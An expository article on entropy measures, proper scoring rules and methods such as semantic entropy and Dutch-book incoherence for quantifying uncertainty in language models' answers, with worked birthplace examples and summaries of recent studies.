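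Logical entropy is the total probability of a set of pairs, so no part of it can be negative. Cox's sum rule gave −0.38 bits for what "Paris or not?", "Lyon or not?" and "France or not?" have in common. Their shared logical entropy is 0, because no two of the four cities get different answers to all three questions.

This has a drawback. Ellerman (2018) proves in *Counting Distinctions* that any two questions with at least two possible answers each make some distinction in common. Two fair coins therefore share a logical entropy of 0.25, the probability that both coins change sides between one throw and the next. Knowing how one coin landed doesn't help predict the other, and Shannon's mutual information is correctly zero. Shannon's measure is therefore better for finding out whether one answer helps predict another.

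### Averages of cont and inf

Carnap and Bar-Hillel's two measures of content lead to the two entropies. In the table below, both measures use the model's credences in place of logical probabilities.

| Answer | Credence p | cont = 1 − p | inf = −log₂ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Lyon | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2.00 |
| Milan | 0.15 | 0.85 | 2.74 |
| Cairo | 0.10 | 0.90 | 3.32 |
| Average, weighted by p | | 0.655 | 1.743 |

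The average of cont is logical entropy, because Σ p(1 − p) = Σ p − Σ p² = 1 − Σ p². Saz and Fekri use this average as their entropy for a set of hypotheses. The average of inf is Shannon entropy by definition. Ellerman converts logical entropy to Shannon entropy by replacing 1 − p with log₂(1/p), and shows that the same replacement works for the formulas for joint and mutual information.

The link holds only if cont and inf are computed from the same probabilities that weight the averages. If m gives each city 0.25 while the weights are the model's credences, the average cont is 0.75 and the average inf is 2 bits, whatever those credences are.

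Averaging also removes the contradiction paradox. "Both Paris and Cairo" still has the highest possible cont, but its credence is 0, so it contributes 0 × 1 = 0. A tautology contributes 1 × 0, which is also 0. A claim contributes the most, 0.25, when its credence is 0.50.

### The Brier score

The product p(1 − p) also arises in grading forecasts. The Brier score of a credence is the squared difference between the credence and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. A credence of 0.75 in "France" scores 0.0625 if the person was born in France and 0.5625 if not.

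Suppose a forecaster has a credence of p in a claim but reports q. The score that the forecaster expects is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The report does not affect p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is zero only if q = p. The forecaster therefore expects the best score only from an honest report. A score with this property is strictly proper.

Other plausible scores are not proper. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) lists the absolute difference between the report and the truth alongside the Brier score. Under the absolute score, someone with a credence of 0.75 in "France" expects a penalty of 0.375 for reporting it honestly but 0.25 for claiming to be certain. Under the Brier score, claiming certainty raises the expected penalty from 0.1875 to 0.25. The British Society for the Philosophy of Science (BSPS) points out in *Accuracy and Calibration* that propriety matters whenever people use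 a track record to pick out good forecasters. The Brier score began as a way to judge weather forecasts.

The score for a partition is the sum of the scores of all its answers. The model scores 0.345 if the person was born in Paris, 0.845 for Lyon, 1.045 for Milan and 1.145 for Cairo. The average of these, weighted by the model's credences, is again 0.655, so logical entropy is the Brier score that an honest forecaster expects. Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, calls this quantity Brier entropy. Shannon entropy is likewise the expected value of the log score, which is minus the log of the credence in the true answer.

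### Scoring all the claims

So far the scores have covered only the four cities. One could also score "France", "Europe", "Paris or Cairo" and every other claim built from the cities. Each claim either includes or leaves out each of the n most specific answers, so there are 2ⁿ claims. Four cities give 16, from the contradiction, which includes no city, to "somewhere", which includes all four.

The expected total has a simple form when the credences are coherent. For any claim A, P(A)(1 − P(A)) is the probability that A is true on one draw and false on a second, independent draw. This equals the sum of pᵢpⱼ over all ordered pairs (i, j) where A includes answer i but not answer j.

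Now take one such pair and ask how many claims it contributes to. Each of these claims must include i and leave out j, but it may include or leave out each of the other n − 2 answers. There are 2ⁿ⁻² such claims, and this number is the same for every pair. The products pᵢpⱼ for all pairs of different answers add up to the logical entropy, so

Σ P(A)(1 − P(A)) = 2ⁿ⁻² × h

where the sum runs over all 2ⁿ claims. For the four cities, the total should be 4 × 0.655 = 2.62.

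| Claims that include | Credences | Sum of P(1 − P) |
|---|---|---|
| No city, or all four | 0, 1 | 0 |
| One city | 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.655 |
| Two cities | 0.75, 0.65, 0.60, 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 1.310 |
| Three cities | 0.90, 0.85, 0.75, 0.50 | 0.655 |
| Total | | 2.620 |

The same factor applies to the actual score once the birthplace is known. Let dᵢ be the credence in answer i minus its truth value. The error in a claim is the sum of the errors of the answers it includes. Squaring these sums and adding them up over all claims gives

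2ⁿ⁻¹ Σ dᵢ² + 2ⁿ⁻² Σ dᵢdⱼ

where the second sum runs over the ordered pairs of different answers. Coherent credences add up to 1, as do the truth values, so the errors add up to 0. This makes the second sum equal to −Σ dᵢ², and the total becomes 2ⁿ⁻² Σ dᵢ². If the person was born in Paris, the model scores 0.345 on the four cities and 1.38 on all 16 claims.

Scoring every claim therefore ranks coherent forecasts exactly as scoring only the finest answers does. Scoring only the finest answers takes far less work, since 30 of them generate more than a billion claims.

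Lewis and Fallis, in a footnote to *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, state that with three answers the score over all claims is twice the score over the partition. Their reasoning applies only to that case, because with three answers every claim is a finest answer, the negation of one, a tautology or a contradiction. With four, there are also claims such as "France" that include two answers and leave out two. A published statement of the result for any number of answers is harder to find, although the proof takes only a few lines.

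The log score has no such identity. If a claim has credence p, its score is −log p if the claim is true and −log(1 − p) if it is false. An honest forecaster with the example's credences expects a total of 11.2 bits over the 16 claims, which is 6.4 times the Shannon entropy. For an even split between Paris and Lyon, the expected total is 8 bits, or 8 times the Shannon entropy.

The rankings can reverse. Lewis and Fallis consider a shift in credences from (1/13, 6/13, 6/13) to (1/7, 6/7, 0) when the first answer is true. The ordinary log score, in natural logarithms, improves from 2.56 to 1.95 because the true answer has gained credence. But the sum of the log scores for the three separate claims gets worse, from 3.80 to 3.89. Including all eight claims doubles both sums, so the reversal remains.

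The Brier identity also requires coherence. Suppose a model gives "Paris" 0.60 and "France" 0.50. A score on the four cities leaves out the credence in "France", so it doesn't reveal the conflict. If both claims are scored, the model would get a better Brier score by giving each 0.55, wherever the person was born.

| Birthplace | Credences 0.60 and 0.50 | Credences 0.55 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.410 | 0.405 |
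| Lyon | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| Outside France | 0.610 | 0.605 |

The table illustrates the accuracy argument for coherence. Lewis and Fallis cite a 2009 proof by Predd and colleagues that the argument holds for any sum of continuous, strictly proper scores for single claims. Entailed claims can thus show that a forecaster is incoherent, though they are redundant if the forecaster is coherent.

### Scoring only some of the claims

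In practice a grader will score a short list of claims, so the result depends on which claims are listed. Suppose a second model gives Paris a probability of 0.60 and Cairo 0.40, and the person was born in Paris.

| Claims scored | Original model | Second model | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four cities | 0.345 | 0.320 | Second |
| All 16 claims | 1.380 | 1.280 | Second |
| Paris, France, Europe | 0.323 | 0.480 | Original |
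| The same, with Paris listed three times | 0.823 | 0.800 | Second |

The second model has more credence in Paris but less in France and Europe. Adding "the capital of France" and "the city with the Eiffel Tower" to the list changes the winner, even though both only repeat the claim about Paris in different words.

Averaging instead of summing does not help. *Accuracy and the Imps*, for example, defines the Brier score as an average over a chosen set of claims. If the set contains only "Paris", the original model scores 0.25. Adding "somewhere", in which every coherent model has credence 1, halves the score to 0.125.

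None of this rewards dishonesty. Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, notes that a weighted sum of strictly proper scores is still strictly proper if every claim has a positive weight. But a strictly proper score isn't necessarily a sensible one. Lewis and Fallis imagine a score that gives a weight of 1 to "squirrels eat nuts" and one millionth to every other claim. It is strictly proper, but it measures little besides someone's confidence that squirrels eat nuts.

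Propriety also doesn't help if forecasters can choose their own questions. *Can you cheat the Brier score?* (2018) describes a hypothetical forecasting site whose competitor asks whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030. The site can expect a better score with no more skill by asking about 2020 instead. A landing before 2020 entails a landing before 2030, so it is a stronger claim, and it was almost certainly false. A model could also choose a weaker claim that is almost certainly true, such as "Europe", for which it expects a score of 0.09 instead of the 0.25 for "Paris".

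Some graders avoid these problems by not allowing answers to overlap. *FutureSim* (2026), a test of AI agents' forecasts, proves that its version of the Brier score is strictly proper, assuming that reported answers and possible outcomes match one to one. The probabilities in a report must sum to at most 1, so a model could not report 0.50 for "Paris" and 0.75 for "France", although both credences are honest and coherent.

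### Near misses

A list of claims also determines the distance between two answers, which is the number of listed claims that are true of one and false of the other. With the list "Paris, France, Europe", Paris and Cairo differ on three claims, but Milan and Cairo differ on only one, the same as Paris and Lyon. With all 16 claims listed, every pair of cities differs on eight, so Lyon is no closer to Paris than Cairo is.

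Dunn and Schoenfield both discuss this last result and credit it to the philosopher Graham Oddie. In Schoenfield's example, our solar system has eight planets, and one person believes that it has seven while another believes that it has one. Across all the claims about the number of planets, the two people are right equally often. Schoenfield proposes giving more weight to claims such as "there are at least six planets" than to contrived ones such as "there are two or seven planets".

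In 1982 the statistician C. R. Rao generalised logical entropy to allow for such differences. Rao's quadratic entropy is the average distance between two independent draws:

Q = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢpⱼ

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between answers i and j, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs. If all different answers are 1 apart, Q is the logical entropy. For the birthplace example, suppose the distance is 1/3 between different cities in the same country, 2/3 between cities in different countries on the same continent, and 1 between cities on different continents.

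| The two draws differ in | Probability | Distance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| City only | 0.250 | 1/3 | 0.083 |
| City and country | 0.225 | 2/3 | 0.150 |
| City, country and continent | 0.180 | 1 | 0.180 |
| Total | 0.655 | | 0.413 |

The total is also the mean of the logical entropies for city, country and continent, (0.655 + 0.405 + 0.180)/3, because each level at which two cities differ adds one third to their distance. Someone who cares mostly about the country can give that level more weight, and Q becomes the corresponding weighted average.

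The same approach can score nested claims by averaging the Brier scores for the city, the country and the continent. Each level is a complete partition, so listing a fact under two names doesn't give it extra weight. An honest forecaster expects a score of Q, and the score is strictly proper because it includes the most specific answers. If the person was born in Paris, a forecaster certain of Lyon scores 0.67, one certain of Milan scores 1.33, and one certain of Cairo scores 2. The ordinary Brier score is 2 for all three.

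Grading by levels also bears on a dispute over the Brier score. Lewis and Fallis describe a detective investigating a murder that Tom committed. The detective's credences are 1/7 for Tom, 3/7 for Dick and 3/7 for Harry. Evidence then clears Harry, and the credences become 1/4 for Tom and 3/4 for Dick. The detective has ruled out a falsehood and learned nothing misleading about Tom or Dick, yet the Brier score worsens from 1.10 to 1.13. Lewis and Fallis conclude that the Brier score does not measure accuracy. Dunn replies that putting so much credence in one false answer is a real loss, and that ruling out a falsehood can move credence further from the truth.

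An example with cities instead of suspects supports Dunn's second point. Suppose Paris is the true answer and has a credence of 1/7, while Lyon and Cairo have 3/7 each. The mean score over the three levels is 0.61. Ruling out Cairo improves it to 0.38, because all the credence is now in France. Ruling out Lyon worsens it to 1.13, because three quarters of the credence is now on the wrong continent. The dispute matters less for honest reporting than for judging accuracy afterwards, since a forecaster who does not yet know the answer still expects the best Brier score from an honest report.

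Oddie argued that no strictly proper score can adequately account for closeness to the truth. Oddie's condition is that a score should never get worse when someone moves all their credence in a set of false answers to the closest of them. The mean over levels violates this condition. Paris and Milan are equally far from the truth if the person was born in Cairo, but certainty about Paris scores 2, which is worse than the 1.67 for an even split between Paris and Milan. Dunn and Schoenfield reject the condition because full confidence in one falsehood is a worse mistake than hedging between two.

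Schoenfield also shows that a weighted absolute score, which rewards closeness whenever two forecasts have equal credence in the truth, has a drawback. Under that score, someone with a credence of 0.90 in eight planets and 0.10 in one planet would expect to do better by moving the 0.10 to seven planets, without any evidence for seven.

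## Semantic entropy: grouping a model's answers by meaning

A scoring rule or an entropy needs a list of answers with a probability for each. A language model that replies in its own words produces only sentences, many of which mean the same thing. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The person was born in Paris" are different strings of tokens, so an entropy over strings counts differences in wording as uncertainty. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed grouping the answers by meaning first and then computing the Shannon entropy of the groups, which they call semantic entropy.

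### The algorithm

1. Ask the model the same question several times, typically ten, and keep all the answers.
2. Use a second model, an entailment classifier, to judge whether each answer entails the others. It labels a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral.
3. Put two answers in the same group only if each entails the other.
4. Give each group a probability and compute the Shannon entropy over the groups.

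The classifier takes the question as input along with each answer, because "Paris" on its own isn't a claim. Answers that entail each other are true in exactly the same cases, so an answer equivalent to one member of a group is equivalent to every member. The algorithm therefore compares a new answer with only one member of each group.

In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over strings is 1.36 bits. Grouping the first two answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits.

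One way to estimate a group's probability is to compute each sentence's probability from its token probabilities, add these up within the group, and rescale so that the groups' totals sum to 1. Another is to use the group's share of the samples, which suits models that output only text. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) found that counting samples worked about as well. The formula in that paper also weights each group by its probability, whereas the 2023 formula for a finite sample, as printed, weights all groups equally, which would change the 0.47 bits above to 1.74.

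### How well it finds errors

Both papers measured success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Kuhn and colleagues tested four OPT models, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, on about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and CoQA, which asks about a supplied passage. With the largest model, semantic entropy scored 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, while counting the groups scored 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, the model's ten answers to a question formed 3.89 groups on average when it was wrong and 1.89 when it was right.

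Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect "confabulations", wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one sample to the next. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy over strings and 0.698 for P(True). They say the method doesn't help when a model makes the same mistake every time.

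*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Semantic entropy scored only 0.55 to 0.60 on four small models. A model that has learned a misconception gives the same wrong answer in sample after sample, so the entropy is low. Probes, simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activations, scored 0.80 to 0.94. But unlike semantic entropy, the probes needed answers that people had labelled right or wrong. A probe trained on TruthfulQA alone also did little better than chance on other question sets.

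Long answers cause a different problem. In *Directional Concentration Uncertainty* (Chattopadhyay, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), semantic entropy scored 0.58 to 0.82 on ordinary text questions. It scored 0.51 and 0.52 when two models answered science questions with images and had to explain each choice and contrast it with the alternatives. This second test had only 150 questions, so its scores are uncertain by up to 0.1.

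The likely reason is that longer answers are rarely equivalent. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.83 between the length of one model's answers and the number of groups they formed. If all ten answers are in different groups, the counting version gives log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, whether the answers contradict one another or differ in one harmless detail. Every such question gets the same value, so the measure can no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

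Other results vary widely. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, *Inv-Entropy* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.68 for semantic entropy on science questions, 0.58 on TriviaQA and 0.52 on the exam questions of MMLU. Its alternative method rephrases the question and examines how the answers change. Ilia and Aziz compared seven scores across 12 combinations of model and question set, using answers graded by people, and semantic entropy never came first or last.

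Part of the variation comes from the grading. Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty and found that 91% used software to grade answers, and only 23% of those checked the grading against human judgement. With a poor automatic grader, the best measure often ranked only fourth to sixth. Grading standards also differ. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference exceeded 0.3, while Chattopadhyay and colleagues required only 0.1 on text questions. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare. These tests used small or older models, so they provide little evidence about the strongest current ones.

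### When one answer entails another

Suppose five samples say "Paris" and five say "in France". The classifier finds that "Paris" entails "in France" but not the reverse. The algorithm requires entailment in both directions, so it forms two groups of five and computes an entropy of 1 bit. The result would be the same if the second five samples said "Cairo", which contradicts "Paris" instead of following from it.

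Farquhar and colleagues report that a model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes "1998". The algorithm put the full dates and the year in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation. Entropy over strings did not produce this error. They conclude that grouping has to take account of context, since the exact day matters for some questions and not for others.

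The underlying problem is that the groups do not form a partition. All ten samples entail "in France", but the algorithm gives it a probability of only 0.50. Cox's entropy has the opposite fault, since it would drop "Paris" and give 0 bits even though the model may still be uncertain about the city.

For short biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule because their classifier missed some real equivalences. Two answers count as the same if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other, so the rule also groups "Paris" with "in France". This relation is not transitive, because "in France" matches both "Paris" and "Lyon", which contradict each other. The result can depend on the order of the samples, because the algorithm compares each answer with only the first member of a group. For example, a model might answer "Paris" four times, "Lyon" four times and "in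 France" twice. If "in France" comes first, all ten answers join its group and the entropy is 0. If "Paris" comes first, "Lyon" forms a separate group and the entropy is 0.97 bits.

### Measures of closeness

Several newer methods replace the yes-or-no test for equivalence with degrees of similarity. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) object in *Kernel Language Entropy* that semantic entropy treats "apple" and "granny smith" as no more alike than "apple" and "house".

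Their method draws a graph with a link between every two answers. Each direction of a link earns 1 point for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, and the link's weight is the sum of the two. Two paraphrases therefore get a weight of 2, "Paris" and "in France" get 1.5, and "Paris" and "Cairo" get 0. Let W be the table of weights and D the diagonal table of each answer's total weight. The method computes

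L = D − W

K = e^(−tL)

K is called the heat kernel because it describes how heat placed on one answer would spread along the links in time t. After rescaling, the eigenvalues of K, which are numbers that summarise it, are non-negative and add up to 1. Their Shannon entropy is the von Neumann entropy, which physicists use for quantum states. K has one large eigenvalue when the answers are closely linked and two when they form two unconnected clusters.

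With t = 1, a set of five "Paris" samples and five "in France" samples scores almost 0, while a set of five "Paris" and five "Cairo" samples scores 1 bit. With t = 0.3, the sets score 0.45 and 1.98 bits, so the values depend heavily on t, although the order stays the same. The heat kernel version had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 72% of 60 combinations of models and question sets. Nikitin and colleagues also prove that a suitable kernel reproduces semantic entropy exactly.

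Kernel Language Entropy represents how close two answers are in meaning but not which one entails the other, because it adds the entailment scores in both directions. A model that answers "Paris" nine times and "in France" once gets the same score as a model that answers "Paris" once and "in France" nine times, even though the first usually names a city and the second rarely does. Rao's quadratic entropy has the same limitation, because the distance between two answers is the same in both directions.

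Nguyen and colleagues measure similarity between pairs directly, without forming groups:

score = −(1/n) Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp(f(aᵢ, aⱼ)/τ)

Here f is the similarity of two answers and τ controls how much the closest ones dominate. An answer similar to many others has a large inner sum, which lowers the score. The similarity can come from word overlap, a classifier's scores or embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). If f is constant within a group and minus infinity between groups, the formula reduces to the counting version of semantic entropy. The method scored better than semantic entropy on average over five question sets, for both main models tested. It is also designed to represent closeness, and although f could be a one-way entailment score, readers could not tell from the resulting single number which answer entailed which.

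Chattopadhyay and colleagues treat each answer's embedding as a direction and measure how widely the directions spread. On the explained answers to image questions, this raised AUROC from 0.52 to 0.56 for one model and from 0.51 to 0.67 for the other. On text questions it was usually slightly worse than semantic entropy. The angle between two answers is the same in either order, so this measure also captures only how close the answers are, not which one entails the other.

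The spectral method of Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, also applies von Neumann entropy to embeddings, but it first asks a model for several interpretations of the question. The total entropy then splits into two parts:

total = average entropy within each interpretation + entropy due to differences between interpretations

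"Where was this person born?" could mean "which city?" or "which country?". If the model always answers "Paris" to the first and "France" to the second, the entropy within each interpretation is 0, and the method attributes all the uncertainty to the question's ambiguity. This helps explain why the answers differ in specificity, but the method does not record that "Paris" entails "France", and a model asked only for a city could also answer "in France".

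The Shapley value, from game theory, is another way to distribute uncertainty over overlapping answers. It gives each contributor the average amount it adds to the total across every order in which the contributors could join. The result represents the direction of entailment only if the total depends on that direction. Dividing a similarity score would show only how similar the answers are.

### Belief functions

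*Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph in which an arrow from one answer to another means that the first entails the second. "Paris" has an arrow to "in France", but there is no arrow back. The method merges answers whose arrows form a loop, since those entail one another, and keeps the remaining arrows. It then interprets each group as a set of the most specific answers, with stronger claims as subsets of weaker ones.

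This lets them apply belief functions, also known as Dempster–Shafer theory. Ordinary probability divides a total weight of 1 among the finest answers. A belief function can also place weight on a less specific claim without dividing it further. The weight m(A), called the mass of A, belongs to exactly the claim A and to nothing more specific. Two sums follow from the masses:

support for A = total mass of the claims that entail A

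plausibility of A = total mass of the claims compatible with A

Suppose five samples say "Paris" and five say "in France", and each carries a mass of 0.1. The first five put 0.5 on "Paris", and the other five put 0.5 on "Paris or Lyon". "France" has a support of 1, because all ten samples entail it. "Paris" has a support of 0.5 and a plausibility of 1, because half the samples entail it and none rule it out. "Lyon" has a support of 0 and a plausibility of 0.5. If the samples are good evidence of the model's credences, its credence in "Paris" lies between 0.5 and 1.

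Two measures separate disagreement from vagueness. The first is due to Ronald Yager and the second to Didier Dubois and Henri Prade:

conflict = −Σ m(A) log₂ plausibility(A)

unspecificity = Σ m(A) log₂ (number of finest answers in A)

In the example, "Paris" and "France" both have a plausibility of 1, so the conflict is 0. "Paris" contains one finest answer and "France" contains two, so the unspecificity is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 bits. If all the mass is on finest answers, conflict equals Shannon entropy and unspecificity is 0.

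| Ten samples | Semantic entropy | Heat kernel, t = 1 | Conflict | Unspecificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Paris, 5 Cairo | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 Paris, 5 in France | 1 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 9 Paris, 1 in France | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 Paris, 9 in France | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.9 |

Only unspecificity differs between the last two rows. High conflict suggests that the model may be wrong. If unspecificity is high without conflict, it makes sense to ask the model for more detail or to accept "France", since all the samples agree on it.

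Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues combine the two kinds of uncertainty in one number. They divide each claim's mass equally among its finest answers, call the result the pignistic probability, and take its Shannon entropy. In the second row of the table, "Paris" gets 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 and the rest of France gets 0.25, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. The last two rows have entropies of 0.29 and 0.99 bits, so this number also reflects the direction of entailment.

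The new method also assigns probability to answers that were not sampled. In one example, the question is whose coronation William Walton wrote the march *Crown Imperial* for. The sampled answers, which include "queen elizabeth" and the more specific "queen elizabeth ii", have a total probability of 0.8 in one scenario and 0.4 in another, but their relative probabilities are the same in both. Semantic entropy rescales each total to 1, so it gives 1.55 bits in both scenarios. The new method assigns the missing 0.2 or 0.6 to the claim that covers every possible answer, and gives 1.83 and 2.20 bits respectively.

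This method outperformed semantic entropy and six other measures significantly more often than not across 40 combinations of models and question sets, with five short answers per question. The gains were small. On TriviaQA, for example, AUROC rose from 0.817 to 0.832 for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. It is unclear how much of the gain came from nesting. For the same model, using only the probability of the missing answers worked better than the full method on two of the four question sets.

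The combined number also performed better than conflict or unspecificity alone. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues explain that a model's errors come from both kinds of uncertainty. The comparison with unspecificity may be unreliable, though, because the paper prints the formula for unspecificity with a minus sign. If the experiments used the printed formula, vaguer answers counted as less uncertain.

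Unspecificity, like cont, depends on the choice of finest answers. If the list includes all 20 districts of Paris, "Paris" contains 20 finest answers and "France" 21, and the ten samples have an unspecificity of 4.36 bits instead of 0.5. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues avoid this by using the coarsest list that can still express the sampled answers. For these samples, the list is Paris, the rest of France and everywhere else. But the value now depends on which other answers are sampled. If one of the five samples of "Paris" had been "Lyon", "France" would contain Paris, Lyon and the rest of the country, and the unspecificity would rise to 0.79 bits, even though the number of "in France" answers would be the same.

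The full method also requires token probabilities, and it suits only short answers. Long sentences have low probabilities, so it would assign nearly all the probability to answers that were not sampled. Measuring just conflict and unspecificity requires only the answer counts.

### Errors in judging entailment

The classifier's mistakes affect every method that relies on entailment. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 generations by hand and found that their classifier judged equivalence correctly 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Even at this accuracy, errors can add up because grouping one set of answers can require many comparisons. Suppose ten differently worded answers all mean "Paris" and each comparison has an independent 5% chance of failing. The algorithm compares nine answers with the first, so there is a 37% chance that at least one comparison fails. A single misplaced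 answer raises the entropy from 0 to 0.47 bits.

The classifier's verdicts can also be inconsistent, for example if it judges A equivalent to B and B equivalent to C, but not A to C. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues found that this was rare for short answers to TriviaQA. Per hundred questions, the original algorithm grouped together at most about one pair that the classifier had not judged equivalent, and separated two or three pairs that the classifier had judged equivalent. The verdicts were therefore mostly consistent, though they could still be incorrect.

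Methods that use the direction of entailment depend on more of these classifications. If the classifier mistakenly finds that "in France" entails "Paris", each answer appears to entail the other, so the method merges them and both conflict and unspecificity fall to 0. If the classifier instead misses that "Paris" entails "in France", the method treats the answers as competing and conflict rises to 1 bit. The second mistake is easy to make because the entailment depends on geography and there is also a Paris in Texas.

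Two answers can also be compatible without either one entailing the other. For example, "in a capital city" and "in France" are both true of Paris. The method of Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues represents only inclusion, so it would treat these answers as mutually exclusive too.

### Agreement and credence

Even with a perfect classifier, the groups show what the model tends to write, which may not match its credences because the sampling settings also affect what it writes. Kuhn and colleagues got their highest AUROC at a temperature of 0.5, while Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 but excluded unlikely tokens. These settings suit error detection, but neither team chose them to reveal credences.

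Researchers also disagree about what kind of uncertainty semantic entropy measures. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) equates it with "aleatoric" uncertainty, which comes from chance. Walha and colleagues call the variation that remains once the question is clear "epistemic", because they attribute it to the model's lack of knowledge. A spread of answers could come from either source, and the samples alone are not enough to tell which.

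*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) takes incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that the model has no stable belief. This is plausible for "Paris" and "Cairo", but a mix of "Paris" and "in France" has at least two other explanations. The model might have a credence close to 1 in "Paris" and vary only in how much detail it gives. Or it might be sure of the country and name Paris half the time as a guess, with a credence much closer to 0.5. The ten samples would look the same in both cases, but asking "which city?" several times could help to tell the cases apart.

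## Testing whether a model's probabilities respect entailment

Asking a model directly for its credences in "Paris" and "France" avoids having to interpret a mix of vague and specific samples, but the two numbers may break the rules of probability. In 2026 several groups of researchers measured how often this happens and how large the violations are.

### Sure losses as a measure

The betting argument for coherence says that anyone who bets at incoherent credences can be made to lose for certain. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that the connection holds in both directions. As Andrews states the theorem for a finite list of claims, someone who bets against a model at its stated credences can profit in every possible case if and only if no probability distribution fits those credences. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees this profit a Dutch book.

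Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence by the size of the best Dutch book. Let pᵢ be the credence in claim i, and let tᵢⱼ be 1 if claim i is true in case j and 0 if it is false. The bettor chooses a stake bᵢ on each claim, where a negative stake means selling the bet instead of buying it. Then

profit in case j = Σᵢ bᵢ(tᵢⱼ − pᵢ)

The measure is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee across all cases when the absolute values of the stakes add up to at most 1.

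Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.60 and "France" a probability of 0.50. A bettor sells half a share in "Paris" and buys half a share in "France", where a full share pays 1 if its claim is true.

| Birthplace | Profit from selling "Paris" | Profit from buying "France" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | −0.20 | +0.25 | +0.05 |
| Lyon | +0.30 | +0.25 | +0.55 |
| Milan or Cairo | +0.30 | −0.25 | +0.05 |

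The model loses at least 0.05 whatever the birthplace. No other bets guarantee more, so its incoherence is 0.05.

The sure profit always equals the distance from the stated credences to the nearest coherent ones, where distance means the largest change to any one credence. Here the nearest coherent credences are 0.55 for both claims, each 0.05 away from the stated one. To see why the profit cannot be larger, suppose that some coherent credences are within d of the stated ones on every claim. At the coherent prices, every bet has an expected profit of zero. Changing each price by at most d adds at most d to the expected profit when the stakes total 1, and a guaranteed profit cannot exceed the expected one. The minimax theorem of game theory proves the other half, that the bettor can always guarantee a profit equal to the smallest such d. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*,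 gives a similar proof and traces the measure to work by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane in 2002.

Checking entailments one pair at a time can miss incoherence. Credences of 0.50 in "Paris", 0.25 in "Lyon" and 0.85 in "France" respect both entailments, but if Paris and Lyon are the only possible answers in France, "France" should have 0.75. A bettor who sells a third of a share in "France" and buys a third of a share in each city makes a sure profit of 0.033. The full measure detects every such conflict among the listed claims. A computer can find the best bets quickly from a list of the possible cases, but not always when complicated logical formulas define the claims.

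### Forecasts of stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 100 stock-days from late 2025. For each stock-day, they gave the model the stock's last 60 daily returns, but not its name, and asked it to forecast the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which allow 16 claims, as the four cities did, or 14 without the contradiction and the tautology. The model gave a probability for each of the 14 in a separate session, as if different users had asked. They collected 365,100 answers, including those from the variations described below.

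The main model, GPT-OSS-120B, had an average incoherence of 0.0021, so changing its probability for each claim by about 0.2 percentage points on average would have made its forecasts coherent. Its incoherence was at least 0.01 on 6 of the 100 stock-days. These errors are small but too large to be due to rounding alone, which could explain at most 0.00005. At the other end of the range, Mistral Small 3.2 averaged 0.199, almost a hundred times as much.

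The models' accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. This may be partly because next-day stock returns are hard for anyone to predict. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in incoherence, but only 32 differed clearly in Brier score.

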